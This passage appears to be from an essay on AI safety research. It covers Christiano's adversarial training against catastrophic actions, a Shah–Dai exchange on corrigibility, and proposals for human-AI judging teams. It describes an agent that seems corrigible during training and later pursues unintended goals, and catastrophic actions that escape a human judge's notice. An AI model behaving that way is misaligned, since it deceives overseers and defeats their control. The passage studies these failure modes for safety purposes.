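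In principle, the method searches every possible environment before each real episode for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds that environment to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent is competent, but searching every environment would take impossibly long. He therefore suggests training a second system, the adversary, to act as the environment and provoke a catastrophe. The agent goes on to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Christiano writes that this approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own, though it may combine well with others.

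Shah doubted that a separate aim was necessary. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and supports their control, and he expected even one of low ability to know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. He wrote that stronger guarantees would be better, but that aiming for corrigibility alone could still be fine if they were too difficult or costly.

Wei Dai, another participant, replied by quoting a different post, in which Christiano argues that good average performance on familiar situations isn't enough because powerful systems that fail may quickly do irreversible damage. Dai took this to mean that training against catastrophes is part of what makes an agent corrigible. Without it, an agent could look corrigible throughout training and then use its intelligence for some unintended goal after people start relying on it. Shah agreed and said it made much more sense to regard this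 training as necessary for corrigibility.

Shah and Dai settled the question by argument, without an experiment. Dai's reply also doesn't refute all of Shah's point. An agent may already know what people would call a catastrophe, as current language models mostly do, so the labels may not have to teach it that. On Dai's account, the labels are there to make the agent act on this knowledge in situations where nobody has tested it. Labels for that purpose can be much less informative about human values, but they have to cover unusual situations, which the Road Runner blocker's labels did not.

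Christiano doesn't expect a human judge to be enough for powerful systems, because they might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person. He proposes using a team of people and AI systems as the judge. The team would need to be more competent than the agent in training and able to find out what information the agent has. The labels would then depend partly on the assisting AI's judgment, and somebody would have to check that its classifications of catastrophes matched people's.
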